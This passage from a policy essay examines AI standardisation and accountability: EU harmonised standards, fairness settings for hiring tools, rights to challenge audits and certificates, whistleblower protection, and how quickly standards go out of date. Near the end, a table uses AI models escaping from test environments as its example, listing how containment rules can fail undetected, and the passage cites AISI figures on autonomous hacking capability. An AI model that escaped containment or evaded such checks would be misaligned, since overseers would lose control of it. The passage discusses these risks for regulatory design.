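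Legislators then postponed the deadline. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, duties for high-risk uses such as employment, education and border control now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

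The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a 2 December bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the standard's presumption of conformity applies only to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. There was no sign by then that the Commission had cited any other standard for the Act.

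A standard of this kind probably leaves the fairness question open, because a company can follow an orderly process with any of the three settings for group B. JTC 21 would have to address it in a different project, on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. It may still avoid choosing, because a committee that needs consensus and can't agree on a measure can tell providers to select a suitable one and document their reasons. That requirement would be as weak as the duty to "consider" a problem in the DNA standard, and it would leave the political choice to each provider.

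In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the whole system. According to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four and to strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also let companies show conformity using certain intermediate results before a standard is finished. These aims conflict, because consulting more people takes time and a draft that companies already rely on is harder to change when someone objects. The Parliament and the member states have yet to decide on the proposal.

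### Two judgments on private rules with public force

In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide the legal status of a harmonised standard. An Irish builder had used crushed stone from a supplier, Irish Asphalt, under a youth centre in Dublin. Floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. A harmonised standard covered this sort of stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the standard.

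The Court of Justice ruled that it could, because such a standard forms part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised the work, and citation in the Official Journal gave it legal effects through the presumption of conformity, even though a private body had written it and nobody had to follow it. The judges also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was good enough under ordinary sales law. By the same reasoning, a provider that follows a standard on bias could probably still lose a discrimination case, although no court has yet ruled on this under the AI Act.

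People need to be able to read standards that are part of the law, but standards bodies sell them and claim copyright in them. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens must be able to find out what the law requires and whether a product meets it.

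The judgment was about access to documents that the Commission holds, and the Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted. The October proposal would write rules on access into legislation and set up registers to make the standards easier to find.

Together, the two cases make it hard to describe a harmonised standard as a private technical document. They help a rejected applicant from group B learn which measure of fairness the committee chose and ask a court what the text means. But she can read the standard only after the committee has chosen, and neither judgment gives her a say in the choice.

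### The case against leaving it to experts

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the best-known criticism of this route in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), three years before the Act became law. They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. Those bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, the groups that might represent the public often lacked the money and expertise to take part, and the Parliament had no binding veto over the standards. JTC 21 has since drawn in more people than they could have expected, and the Commission has pressed it on fundamental rights, but the Parliament still has no binding veto.

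In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, Solow-Niederman (2023) looked at examples from the EU, China and the United States and concluded that standards are neither objective nor neutral. She thought this made reform difficult, because governments like standards for appearing to offer a single best way of doing something and may find them less useful once everyone admits that they involve political choices. She may be too pessimistic. People obey speed limits while knowing that politicians chose the number. A standard that openly chose equal error rates could work similarly, provided that people accepted its writers' right to make that choice.

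Abdu and Jacobs (2026) examine that right in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. In other fields, they write, experts first agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. In AI, the tests often come first and replace the standard. A company that publishes a test for bias or election misinformation starts to look like an authority on those subjects, though it has consulted nobody affected. The people who design the test have still decided whose harms matter and which languages and social groups to include.

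Abdu and Jacobs are more critical of companies' benchmarks than of JTC 21, which at least has procedures for consultation and consensus. They don't think procedures are enough, and point out that private interests have captured standards bodies before. They want agreed standards to come before the tests, and they want affected people and experts in the relevant harms to help write those standards. Their essay is about how companies and officials talk, so it can't show how often that talk has misled a regulator.

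In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) go further and argue that companies can gain from evaluations by using them to influence future law. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that firms can use technology either to avoid existing law or to influence future law. Companies present the science of testing as rigorous but immature, which supports the case for voluntary if-then commitments now and binding rules later. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic cited the "nascency" of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early.

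Yew and Judge do not claim that the tools are useless or that the companies are insincere. Anthropic's argument may have been correct, given how much trouble it later had with its own biology tests. By 2026 OpenAI was supporting a bill that would require embedded evaluators, which complicates the claim that companies use tests to avoid legislation. Still, a company that designs the tests has a great deal of influence over which questions legislators think they can ask.

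### The case for delegation

The opposing view is that setting an aim and leaving the means to experts is compatible with democracy. A parliament can require lifts to be safe without debating the thickness of the cable. Hennessy and Mügge list the usual advantages of standards bodies, which have expertise that legislators lack and can update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. A parliament that disliked the result could still change the law.

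Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom, the nonprofit that proposes independent verification organisations. He has argued that independent verification can keep facts separate from politics. Politicians would decide what they want, and verifiers with no stake in the answer would establish whether a system delivers it. Whether verifiers competing for clients would remain disinterested is a separate dispute. Dividing political questions from factual ones is attractive because arguments about AI often make no progress when the two sides can't agree even on what a system does.

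Critics such as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree with the defenders that engineers have more technical expertise, but that they should not decide how much discrimination a society tolerates. The two sides disagree about whether a legislature can state its aims precisely enough to leave only technical questions. It nearly can for lifts, because almost everyone agrees on what a safe lift is and nobody benefits when a cable snaps. This is harder for a ban on discrimination, because people agree less about what counts as discrimination.

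### Both views and the hiring tool

Suppose the law says only that hiring software must not discriminate. Each of the three settings for group B fits some sensible reading of that law, so whoever writes the standard decides whether more of the errors fall on group B's good candidates or on the employer. The critics are right about this case. An independent verifier wouldn't help, because every figure in the table is already accurate. The verifier could certify equal reliability and unequal error rates in the same report, and the parties would still disagree about which mattered.

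Now suppose the law requires that a good candidate's chance of selection differ by no more than 3 percentage points between the two groups. In the example, this rules out equal reliability and equal selection rates. It leaves open questions such as how many applicants the auditor must sample, what to do about those who don't state their group, and how certain the result has to be. Experts can answer these better than legislators, and a verifier can check whether a given tool complies. Freedman's division between facts and politics mostly works here.

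It doesn't work completely, because someone still has to decide who is a good candidate. Employers usually rely on managers' ratings of past staff. Suppose those ratings are unfair to group B, so that 300 of its applicants would do the job well but only 200 of them are recorded as good candidates. The tool selects 160 of those 200. It also selects 20 of the overlooked 100, the same 20% rate as for everyone else recorded as unsuitable. That makes 180 of the 300 good candidates, or 60%. An audit based on the records would report 80% for group B and find the two groups equal. The verifier's arithmetic would be correct, but by relying on the records, the verifier would have sided with the managers in a dispute about who deserves the job.

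Legislators sometimes write vague aims because they can't foresee every use. The Act's high-risk rules cover uses from hiring to border control, and which kind of error is worse depends on the use. But Hennessy and Mügge mention a less flattering reason from earlier research, which is that policymakers may be glad to have technical bodies settle a sensitive issue out of public view. Delegation can also help a law pass, since people who would never agree on a measure of fairness can still vote for a vague aim. Their disagreement then moves to a committee that has even less authority to settle it.

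Wider membership of JTC 21 would help but would not solve the problem. With more trade unionists and equality lawyers, the committee would be less likely to overlook the good candidates in group B, but it would still have to pick a setting or leave the choice to providers. It would be better for the committee to send such choices back. For each kind of use, it could set out the possible measures, the errors each would produce and who would bear them, and ask the Commission to put the decision to elected representatives before the committee finished the standard. This would be slow, and the EU has already postponed the high-risk duties once because the standards were late. It would be practical only for the few choices that shift large burdens from one group to another, and the committee would need outside help to recognise them.

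## Rights to challenge standards, audits and certificates

To learn which of its choices will burden a particular group, a standards committee could ask the group's members, but they are hard to find and may not realise that the standard will affect them. The committee could also let them object once they discover that it does. A contestation right entitles a challenger to have an objection heard and answered by a body that can change the outcome. A challenger is anyone outside the agreement between the assessed party and its assessor, such as a rejected job applicant, a defendant, a trade union or a rival company.

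### What challengers notice and what they miss

In the earlier example, an auditor who reported a serious fault lost an average of 30 in future business. A rejected applicant has no business to lose, and may get an interview or compensation if she shows that the hiring tool misjudged her. She may be wrong about the tool, but she has a reason to keep looking where an auditor who depends on the client might stop.

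An applicant may know about a problem that the standard's writers never considered. Suppose a tool scores applicants on a timed game that a blind applicant's screen reader can't read. The applicant notices this within a minute, but an audit under New York's Local Law 144 can be complete and correct without detecting it, because the auditor calculates ratios by sex and race, not disability.

But challenges reveal only some kinds of error. Good candidates may complain when a tool rejects them, but nobody unsuitable will complain about being selected. Defendants contest DNA results that wrongly implicate them, but a guilty person whom the software wrongly clears has no reason to object. A standards body that listened only to complaints would keep reducing the errors that harm the people being assessed and might well increase the errors that benefit them. An applicant also can't tell from her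 own rejection whether the tool turns away one good candidate in five or one in two, so finding the error rate requires an audit.

### Public-interest groups as a third party

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the classic argument for giving outsiders a formal role in regulation. An inspector who deals with the same firm for years often achieves more by persuasion than by prosecuting every fault. But the long relationship and the inspector's discretion make it easier for the firm to win the inspector over. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, which they called tripartism. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same power as the regulator to take the firm to court.

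Such a group may not need to sue often. In the auditor example, the auditor loses 30 by reporting honestly and 200 if a false pass is exposed, so the expected losses are equal when the chance of exposure is 15%. If the group raises the chance above 15%, the auditor can expect to lose less by reporting honestly, even if the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

The firm could win over the group as well, or the group could be so hostile that it blocks sensible compromises. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the group's position open to competition, so that a rival could replace it. That would be difficult in frontier AI, where few outside groups have the expertise and most of those need a company's cooperation to use it.

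Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply similar ideas to AI companies. Some already consult the public. Anthropic, for instance, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. Cohen and Suzor think such exercises are insufficient because the company usually decides who takes part, what they discuss and whether to act on the result. They think outsiders also need ways to organise, get information that doesn't come from the company, and appeal to more than one centre of power.

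Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits, was challenged from several centres of power. Complaints to the department, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and a Royal Commission exposed its errors and illegality. The case can't show which of these was essential, but it suggests how much effort a successful challenge may take.

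### The parts of a contestation right

A legal right to object can be almost useless in practice. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model by Lyons and colleagues in which policy has to specify what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review applies. A person then needs to know about the decision and that she can contest it, get an explanation, and have a way to start the review. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds published timelines and remedies that correct the rules as well as the outcome.

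Combining these with the legal questions of proof and retaliation gives eight parts:

| Part | What it settles | What happens to a rejected applicant without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Who may object | She has to persuade somebody else to object for her |
| Information | What she can learn about the tool, its tests and the reasons for the decision | She can't tell whether she has a case |
| Forum | Which body hears the objection | She has nowhere to take it, or only the employer |
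| Deadline | How long she has to object, and how long the body has to respond | The answer may come long after someone else has the job |
| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | She may have to prove a fault in software she can't inspect |
| Duty to answer | Whether the body must decide and give reasons | The body can file her complaint and do nothing |
| Remedy | What the body can change | She wins the argument and the rejection stands |
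| Protection from retaliation | What an employer may do to people who complain | She and any witnesses may keep quiet |

Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 1,000 candidates. Half of them learn that software was involved, and a fifth of those get an explanation that reveals the mistake, which leaves 100. Ten of the 100 complain. A quarter of the complaints reach the right office, and half of those succeed. On average, this corrects 1.25 of the 1,000 mistakes. If every complaint reached the right office, the figure would rise to only 5, because 990 of the candidates never complain.

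How much that matters depends on the remedy. A successful complaint that only gets the applicant an interview does nothing for the other 999 or so candidates. But if the body can order the employer to correct the tool, one success may help everyone who applies afterwards.

Legislators also have to choose how much of this to spell out. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* cites the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who distinguish a contestation rule, which fixes details such as notice and timelines in advance, from a contestation standard, which grants the right and leaves the details to others. They also distinguish laws that only provide a procedure from laws that state the grounds on which a challenger can win. A procedure without grounds has much the same weakness as the DNA standard, because a body can hear every objection without ever having to uphold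 one.

### European routes

EU law offers separate routes for challenging standards, certificates, AI systems and general-purpose models, which other companies build products on. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a national government or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission must then decide whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the Official Journal. Withdrawal is a powerful remedy because it ends the presumption of conformity, but a trade union or a rejected applicant can only ask a government or the Parliament to object.

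The other routes in the table come from the AI Act, except for internal appeals at ISO, the international standards body. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has authorised to certify systems. A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model.

| Target and route | Who may use it | Who is left out | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard: formal objection | National governments, the European Parliament | Companies, unions, individuals | A decision by the Commission |
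| International standard: appeal within ISO | National standards bodies | Everyone else, unless a national body acts for them | A ruling by a higher body within ISO |
| Certificate: appeal against a notified body (Article 44) | The Act doesn't specify | Possibly everyone except the provider | The Act requires a procedure but doesn't describe it |
| Assessor: inquiry into a notified body's competence (Article 37) | The Commission | Outsiders, who can send evidence but can't demand an inquiry | Corrective measures if the body falls short, including loss of its authorisation |
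| AI system: complaint (Article 85) | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Nobody | The authority takes the complaint into account |
| Decision: explanation (Article 86) | A person whom a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms | People harmed by systems for critical infrastructure, and groups with no decision of their own to contest | An explanation from the organisation that used the system |
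| General-purpose model: complaint (Article 89) | Downstream providers | Ordinary users, researchers, the public | No express duty to decide |
| General-purpose model: alert (Article 90) | The Act's scientific panel of independent experts | Everyone else | The AI Office may investigate |

The routes open to most people tend to require the least of the authorities. Anyone can complain under Article 85, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its general supervision and handle it under its own procedures. The Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. The formal objection does require a decision, but ordinary people can't lodge it. An independent researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a general-purpose model can tell the AI Office about it, but has neither the downstream provider's right to complain nor the scientific panel's power to issue an alert.

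Article 44 of the EU AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions but does not say who can use it. The Commission's 2021 draft would have opened it to "parties having a legitimate interest" in the decision. Under the final text, a union or a patients' group might have a right of appeal in one member state and not in another. The question hardly arises for hiring software, because its providers assess their own systems and no notified body issues a certificate.

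American standards bodies let a somewhat wider range of people appeal, but they usually hear only complaints about procedure. Jin and colleagues report that the board responsible for the DNA standard ASB 018 must follow the American National Standards Institute's requirements for openness, balance and due process. The institute's rules allow appeals from people whose interests a standard directly and materially affects. A defence lawyer, for example, could argue that the board had ignored her comments on the word "sufficient". If the board had considered her comments properly and kept the word, she would probably lose, even if the word required very little of laboratories.

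Cohen and Suzor suggest letting members of standards bodies publish dissenting opinions and making key posts, such as the chair, open to challenge. Published dissents would also help anyone who later challenges a standard. If a member of Europe's AI committee had warned in writing that a fairness measure would exclude half of one group's good candidates, a government considering a formal objection would know to examine that measure.

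### Employees who report problems

Engineers often know more about a system's faults than any applicant does, but they can lose their jobs for talking about them. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects current and former workers, contractors, trainees, and job candidates who learned of a breach during recruitment. They must have reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true. The recipient must acknowledge a report, normally within seven days, and give feedback within about three months, or up to six in some cases when the report goes to an authority. If the reporter then suffers a disadvantage at work, the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds.

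This right has most of the eight parts, including a deadline and a favourable burden of proof. But the Directive covers only people with a connection through work, which excludes users and outside researchers. It also protects the reporter without letting her require the authority to withdraw a product.

California's SB 53 is narrower, as its new protection covers only those employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

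A contractor, or an engineer on an ordinary product team, would have to rely on laws other than SB 53. The act also protects only reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so the new protection would probably not cover conversations like those at issue in the OpenAI dismissals. Even when a developer invites evaluators in, its staff may be unsure whether the law protects them when they answer questions.

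### A rejected applicant in New York

Suppose a good candidate applies for a job in New York City in December 2026 and gets a rejection within an hour. If the employer screened her with an automated tool covered by Local Law 144, it should have told her at least ten business days beforehand and named the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must also tell her how to request an alternative selection process, although the city's rules don't require the employer to offer one. She can look for the published bias audit, but it won't explain her rejection.

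If an employer has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, a job applicant gets no notice and finds no audit. She may not suspect that software rejected her. Connecticut will require more informative notices from October 2027. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), they must give the tool's trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses, where the data come from and how to contact the organisation using it. Connecticut doesn't require a bias audit, though, so an applicant there would know more about her own case but less about how the tool treats other applicants.

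In New York, her next step is to complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, online or through the city's 311 hotline. According to RiskTemplate, the State Comptroller's audit (Report 2024-N-6) counted two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025. National Law Review's summary of the audit gives the number only as "very few".

The Comptroller's staff tested the hotline by calling it with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* puts the number of calls at 12, which would mean nine failed. According to DCI Consulting, operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

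Twelve calls are too few to give a precise failure rate, but lost calls alone can't explain why there were so few complaints. If the hotline lost three in four calls and both recorded complaints came by phone, people would have made about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million. Most potential complainants probably never tried, because they didn't know that a tool had assessed them, hadn't heard of the law or saw nothing to gain. Some employers may also have complied, but the fact that there were only two complaints is very weak evidence of that.

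The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to DCI Consulting, it agreed to publish clearer instructions, train staff and track complaints, but declined to investigate why it received so few. It also declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Better routing of complaints will help people who already know they have one, but not applicants who never received a notice.

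The department's settlement with DoorDash is a possible model for a better channel. WilmerHale reports that the company must support a platform that lets workers send details of their trips directly to the department's data analysts. A similar platform for job applicants would let the department spot patterns that no single applicant could see.

### Going to court over a hiring tool

The applicant can also rely on ordinary discrimination law. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that federal law covers applicants whom an automated tool screens out before any human looks at their applications. Federal law also bars retaliation against workers who report discrimination. To win a federal case about a tool's effects, the applicant generally must identify the practice and show that it disadvantages her group. The employer must then show that the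 practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

A published impact ratio of 0.5 would help a job applicant a great deal at the first step of a discrimination claim. Without it, she has to gather evidence about other applicants herself. In New York she normally has 300 days to file a federal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In 2025 the agency stopped pursuing charges based only on a practice's effects, but she can still sue privately once it issues her a right-to-sue notice. She may also have claims under state and city law.

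Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, has already taken this approach. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating, and the ruling did not decide whether it had. The case combined many separate rejections into a single claim that could justify the cost of expert evidence.

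New York City's proposed POWER Act would go further in consumer protection. According to Legal 500, the bill, announced in October 2026, would let individuals, workers and small businesses sue over unfair or unlawful practices, and let nonprofits sue on behalf of the general public. Whether a job applicant could use it to enforce a bias audit requirement would depend on the final text and how courts read it.

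### The same applicant in the EU

If an EU employer had rejected the applicant, she would have to start with older laws, because the AI Act's duties for hiring software apply only from December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets her contest a significant decision based solely on automated processing and ask for a person to review it. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice extended this to credit scores that the final decision-maker relies on heavily. An employer might still avoid Article 22 if a recruiter makes a real decision and uses the score as only one consideration.

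She can also ask how the tool used her data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. A company that claims a trade secret must give the material to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. If she complains to a data protection authority and hears nothing about progress for three months, she can go to court. As written, this is a stronger duty to answer than the one in Article 85 of the AI Act.

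These rights help the applicant with her own application more than they help her change the tool. Keller (2022) points out in *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* that the GDPR serves the people whose data a company holds and does not provide a general means of serving the public interest. A recruiter might review her file and invite her to an interview but leave in place the cut-off that rejected half of the good candidates in her group.

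A rejected applicant could challenge the software's cut-off through a discrimination claim. Under EU equality law, the employer has to prove that there was no discrimination, but only once the applicant establishes facts that suggest it. In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled on a claim by Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The Court held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. It added that a complete refusal to disclose information could count as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. An employer that refuses to explain its software therefore takes some risk, but the applicant can't be sure that the refusal will be enough to shift the burden of proof.

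From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk tool to make or assist such decisions will have to tell her so. She will be able to request an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act and complain under Article 85. Article 86 probably won't help her sooner, because it depends on the tool's classification as high-risk. Even after that date, she won't have a certificate to contest, and she can't formally object to the standard the provider followed. The EU's rules on collective actions by consumer groups cover the AI Act, but they may not help her, since a job seeker probably isn't acting as a consumer.

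New York City requires employers to publish a hiring tool's impact ratios, which compare its results across groups, but doesn't require them to explain a rejection to the applicant. The EU will require an explanation, but its AI Act doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios. A rejected applicant would want both to show that the tool misjudged her because of her group.

### When courts look behind a DNA standard

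Criminal defendants have a much fuller right to contest software. In a federal case, the defence can ask the judge to exclude expert evidence as unreliable, and the prosecution must show that the evidence is more likely than not reliable enough for a jury to hear. The defendant has standing to object, a court to hear the objection, lawyers, access to at least some of the laboratory's records, and a ruling before the evidence reaches the jury.

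Jin and colleagues describe federal cases in which this made a difference. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded results from DNA software because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had established when they tested it. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, a court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds. Results could be excluded because the laboratory hadn't shown that the software worked on samples like these, even if the defence hadn't proved that it had made a mistake.

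In *U.S. v. Anderson*, by contrast, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admission. Federal judges weigh several factors when they assess reliability, including whether standards control how a technique operates, so compliance need not have decided the case. But compliance alone was weak evidence that the software was reliable, because ASB 018 can be satisfied with very little testing.

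The cases concern different evidence, so they don't show that one court was careful and another careless. In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the judges could compare the sample with limits that a laboratory had recorded. Judges can't make that comparison if the laboratory never sets limits, and none of the five validation reports discussed earlier contains limits based on its errors. A laboratory that reports its failures candidly may therefore lose cases that a vaguer laboratory wins. Standards can correct this by requiring every laboratory to state its limits, and courts can do so by treating missing limits as a reason for doubt.

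A ruling that excludes evidence also applies only to the case at hand. Other defendants can cite the ruling, but the laboratory can keep using the software and the standards board doesn't have to respond. If courts sent these rulings to the board and it had to respond, each successful challenge could also improve the standard.

### The burden on individuals and the advantage of money

Relying on challengers to enforce standards may shift the cost of enforcement to people who have just suffered a loss. Suppose a faulty tool costs each of 400 rejected job applicants 2,000 in lost wages. A lawsuit costs 60,000 and has a 30% chance of winning full compensation, whether one applicant sues or all 400 do. An applicant who sues alone can expect to recover 600, far less than the lawsuit costs. Together, the 400 can expect to recover 240,000, four times the cost. The claim is therefore worth bringing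 only if applicants can find one another and share the expense.

Cohen and Suzor list practical obstacles to suing. Courts may demand proof of a concrete injury, which makes it hard to challenge a danger before it causes harm. They may also require a separate assessment of each person's loss. Damages may be too low to attract lawyers, and a company may try to bar class actions in its terms of service. Relaxing the rules on who can sue won't help much if the law sets no clear limit for courts to enforce.

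Public-interest groups can take on some of the burden, but Keller thinks few outside professional organisations can afford it, and even those often rely on crowdfunding. He also reports the complaint that such groups are self-appointed and sometimes work with profit-seeking law firms. This would be a serious objection if a group could change a standard on its own, but a right to challenge only lets it make its case to a body that decides. Other affected people should be able to tell that body that the group doesn't speak for them.

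Companies can use the same rights, and usually have more money to do so. A developer might contest a competitor's certificate mainly to delay the competitor's launch, or challenge every strict standard until the committee weakens it. But informal influence may favour companies even more than formal rights do. Cohen and Suzor report that outside groups often need personal contacts or a public scandal to get a technology company's attention, and that companies respond more readily to groups that bring in revenue.

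A self-interested challenge can also benefit the public. The builder's lawsuit in *James Elliott*, for example, clarified the legal status of harmonised standards. A rival may be the only outsider with enough expertise to notice that a test doesn't work. It makes more sense to judge a challenge by its evidence than by its motive, and to charge costs to challengers who act in bad faith. Cohen and Suzor want objective criteria for access, which would screen out vexatious challengers without letting the company or committee under challenge decide who qualifies.

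### Do legal challenges cause paralysis?

A right to challenge may also cause delay. Thomas McGarity, an American law professor, argued this about government rules in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Companies and campaigners can then challenge the final rule in court. McGarity thought that demanding judges, and the analyses required by Congress and the White House, had "ossified" this process. Agencies spent years preparing for every possible objection, became reluctant to revise old rules, and turned to informal guidance that was easier to issue and harder to contest.

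If he was correct, rights to challenge AI standards could make the standards more rigid, which is one of the problems those rights are meant to fix. A committee that expects to be sued over its wording might write vaguer requirements or leave an outdated test in place.

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim with data on large numbers of rules. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they examined federal rules since the 1980s and found that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from issuing many rules or finishing them in reasonable time. Some requirements were associated with faster completion. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they studied the Department of the Interior's rules from 1950 to 1990, a period that includes the years when courts became more demanding. They found only mixed and fairly weak evidence that ossification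 was a serious and widespread problem.

These results are evidence against a general freeze, but they are weaker evidence about controversial rules. Most federal rules are routine, and few of them attract a lawsuit. Richard Pierce, another administrative lawyer, argued in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the delays mainly affect the small number of important and controversial rules. Counts of finished rules also omit any that an agency abandoned or never dared to start. An AI standard on bias would probably resemble the controversial rules more than the routine ones. A right to challenge is therefore unlikely to paralyse a whole standards programme, but it could still cause long delays to a few of the most important standards.

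The AI Act's standards fell years behind schedule, but there is no sign that formal objections caused the delay. The subject was new, and a large committee had to reach consensus. Removing rights to challenge would not have solved those problems.

The harm caused by a slow challenge depends largely on whether the certificate stays valid while the challenge is pending. Suppose outsiders challenge 100 certificates, each challenge takes six months to decide, and ten prove justified. If every challenge automatically suspends the certificate, 90 sound systems are kept off the market for a total of 540 months. If no challenge does, ten faulty systems stay in use for a total of 60 months. Automatic suspension is the better rule only if a month with a faulty system in use does more than nine times as much harm as a month without a sound one.

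That could be true of a system that might help someone build a weapon, but probably not of most office software. A body could also suspend a certificate only when the challenger's initial evidence is strong, and set a short deadline for the final decision. A standard could stay in force during an objection, with a warning attached to the disputed clause. If the objection succeeded, the committee would have to revise the clause by a fixed date.

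## How standards are revised in the light of experience

When a committee has to rewrite one disputed clause by a fixed date, changes in the technology may already have made the rest of the standard outdated. How much this matters depends on how fast AI systems change and what kind of rules the standard contains.

### Nine doublings in three years

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, analysed METR's figures for software tasks and estimated that this length had doubled about every four months since late 2024.

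Suppose a committee takes three years to write a standard and the trend continues. Thirty-six months contain nine doublings, and 2^9 is 512. If models could handle 16-minute tasks when the drafting began, they could handle tasks of about 137 hours, or more than three working weeks, when the standard came out. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 36 months |
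|---|---|---|
| 4 months | METR's software tasks | 512 times |
| 4.2 months | The same, without the model Claude Mythos Preview | About 380 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI's hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | About 200 times |
| 8 months | AISI's hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | About 23 times |

AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks changed so much between November and February that a committee relying on the November figure would have had to multiply its forecast by nine.

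Task length also doesn't measure risk, because the harm a model can do depends on who can use it, what safeguards it has and how well its targets defend themselves. A model that completes tasks 512 times longer is therefore not 512 times more dangerous. The simulated company networks in AISI's harder tests have no active defenders.

Still, parts of a standard can go out of date quickly. By May 2026, two models had near-perfect results on the longest of AISI's hacking tasks, even though AISI limited how much text they could process. If a standard had named those tasks as its test, assessors could no longer have used them to tell the best models apart. A requirement that someone independent of the product team can stop a release would have stayed useful much longer.

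### Rules for steps, results and management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A rule can prescribe the steps a firm takes, set the result it must achieve, or require it to plan and manage its own risks. Here is how each might deal with AI models that escape from a test:

| Design | Example | Where it suits | How it can fail |
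|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | Disconnect the test computers from the internet | Firms work alike and their technology is stable | The model gets out by a route the rule doesn't mention |
| Required result | No model under test may reach an outside system | The government can measure the result cheaply | Nobody notices the breach |
| Required management | List the ways a model could get out, choose controls, monitor them and correct failures | Firms differ and results are hard to measure | Staff don't follow the plan, or the plan is poor |

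By this reasoning, frontier AI mainly needs the third design, because the technology changes from month to month and outsiders can't measure safety directly. California's SB 53, which makes safety frameworks compulsory, takes roughly this approach.

American meat inspection changed in a similar way in the 1990s. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which revealed little about bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to list the hazards at every stage of its work and find the points where it could control them. Before the checks begin, the plant must set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decide how often to check it and what to do when a check fails. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

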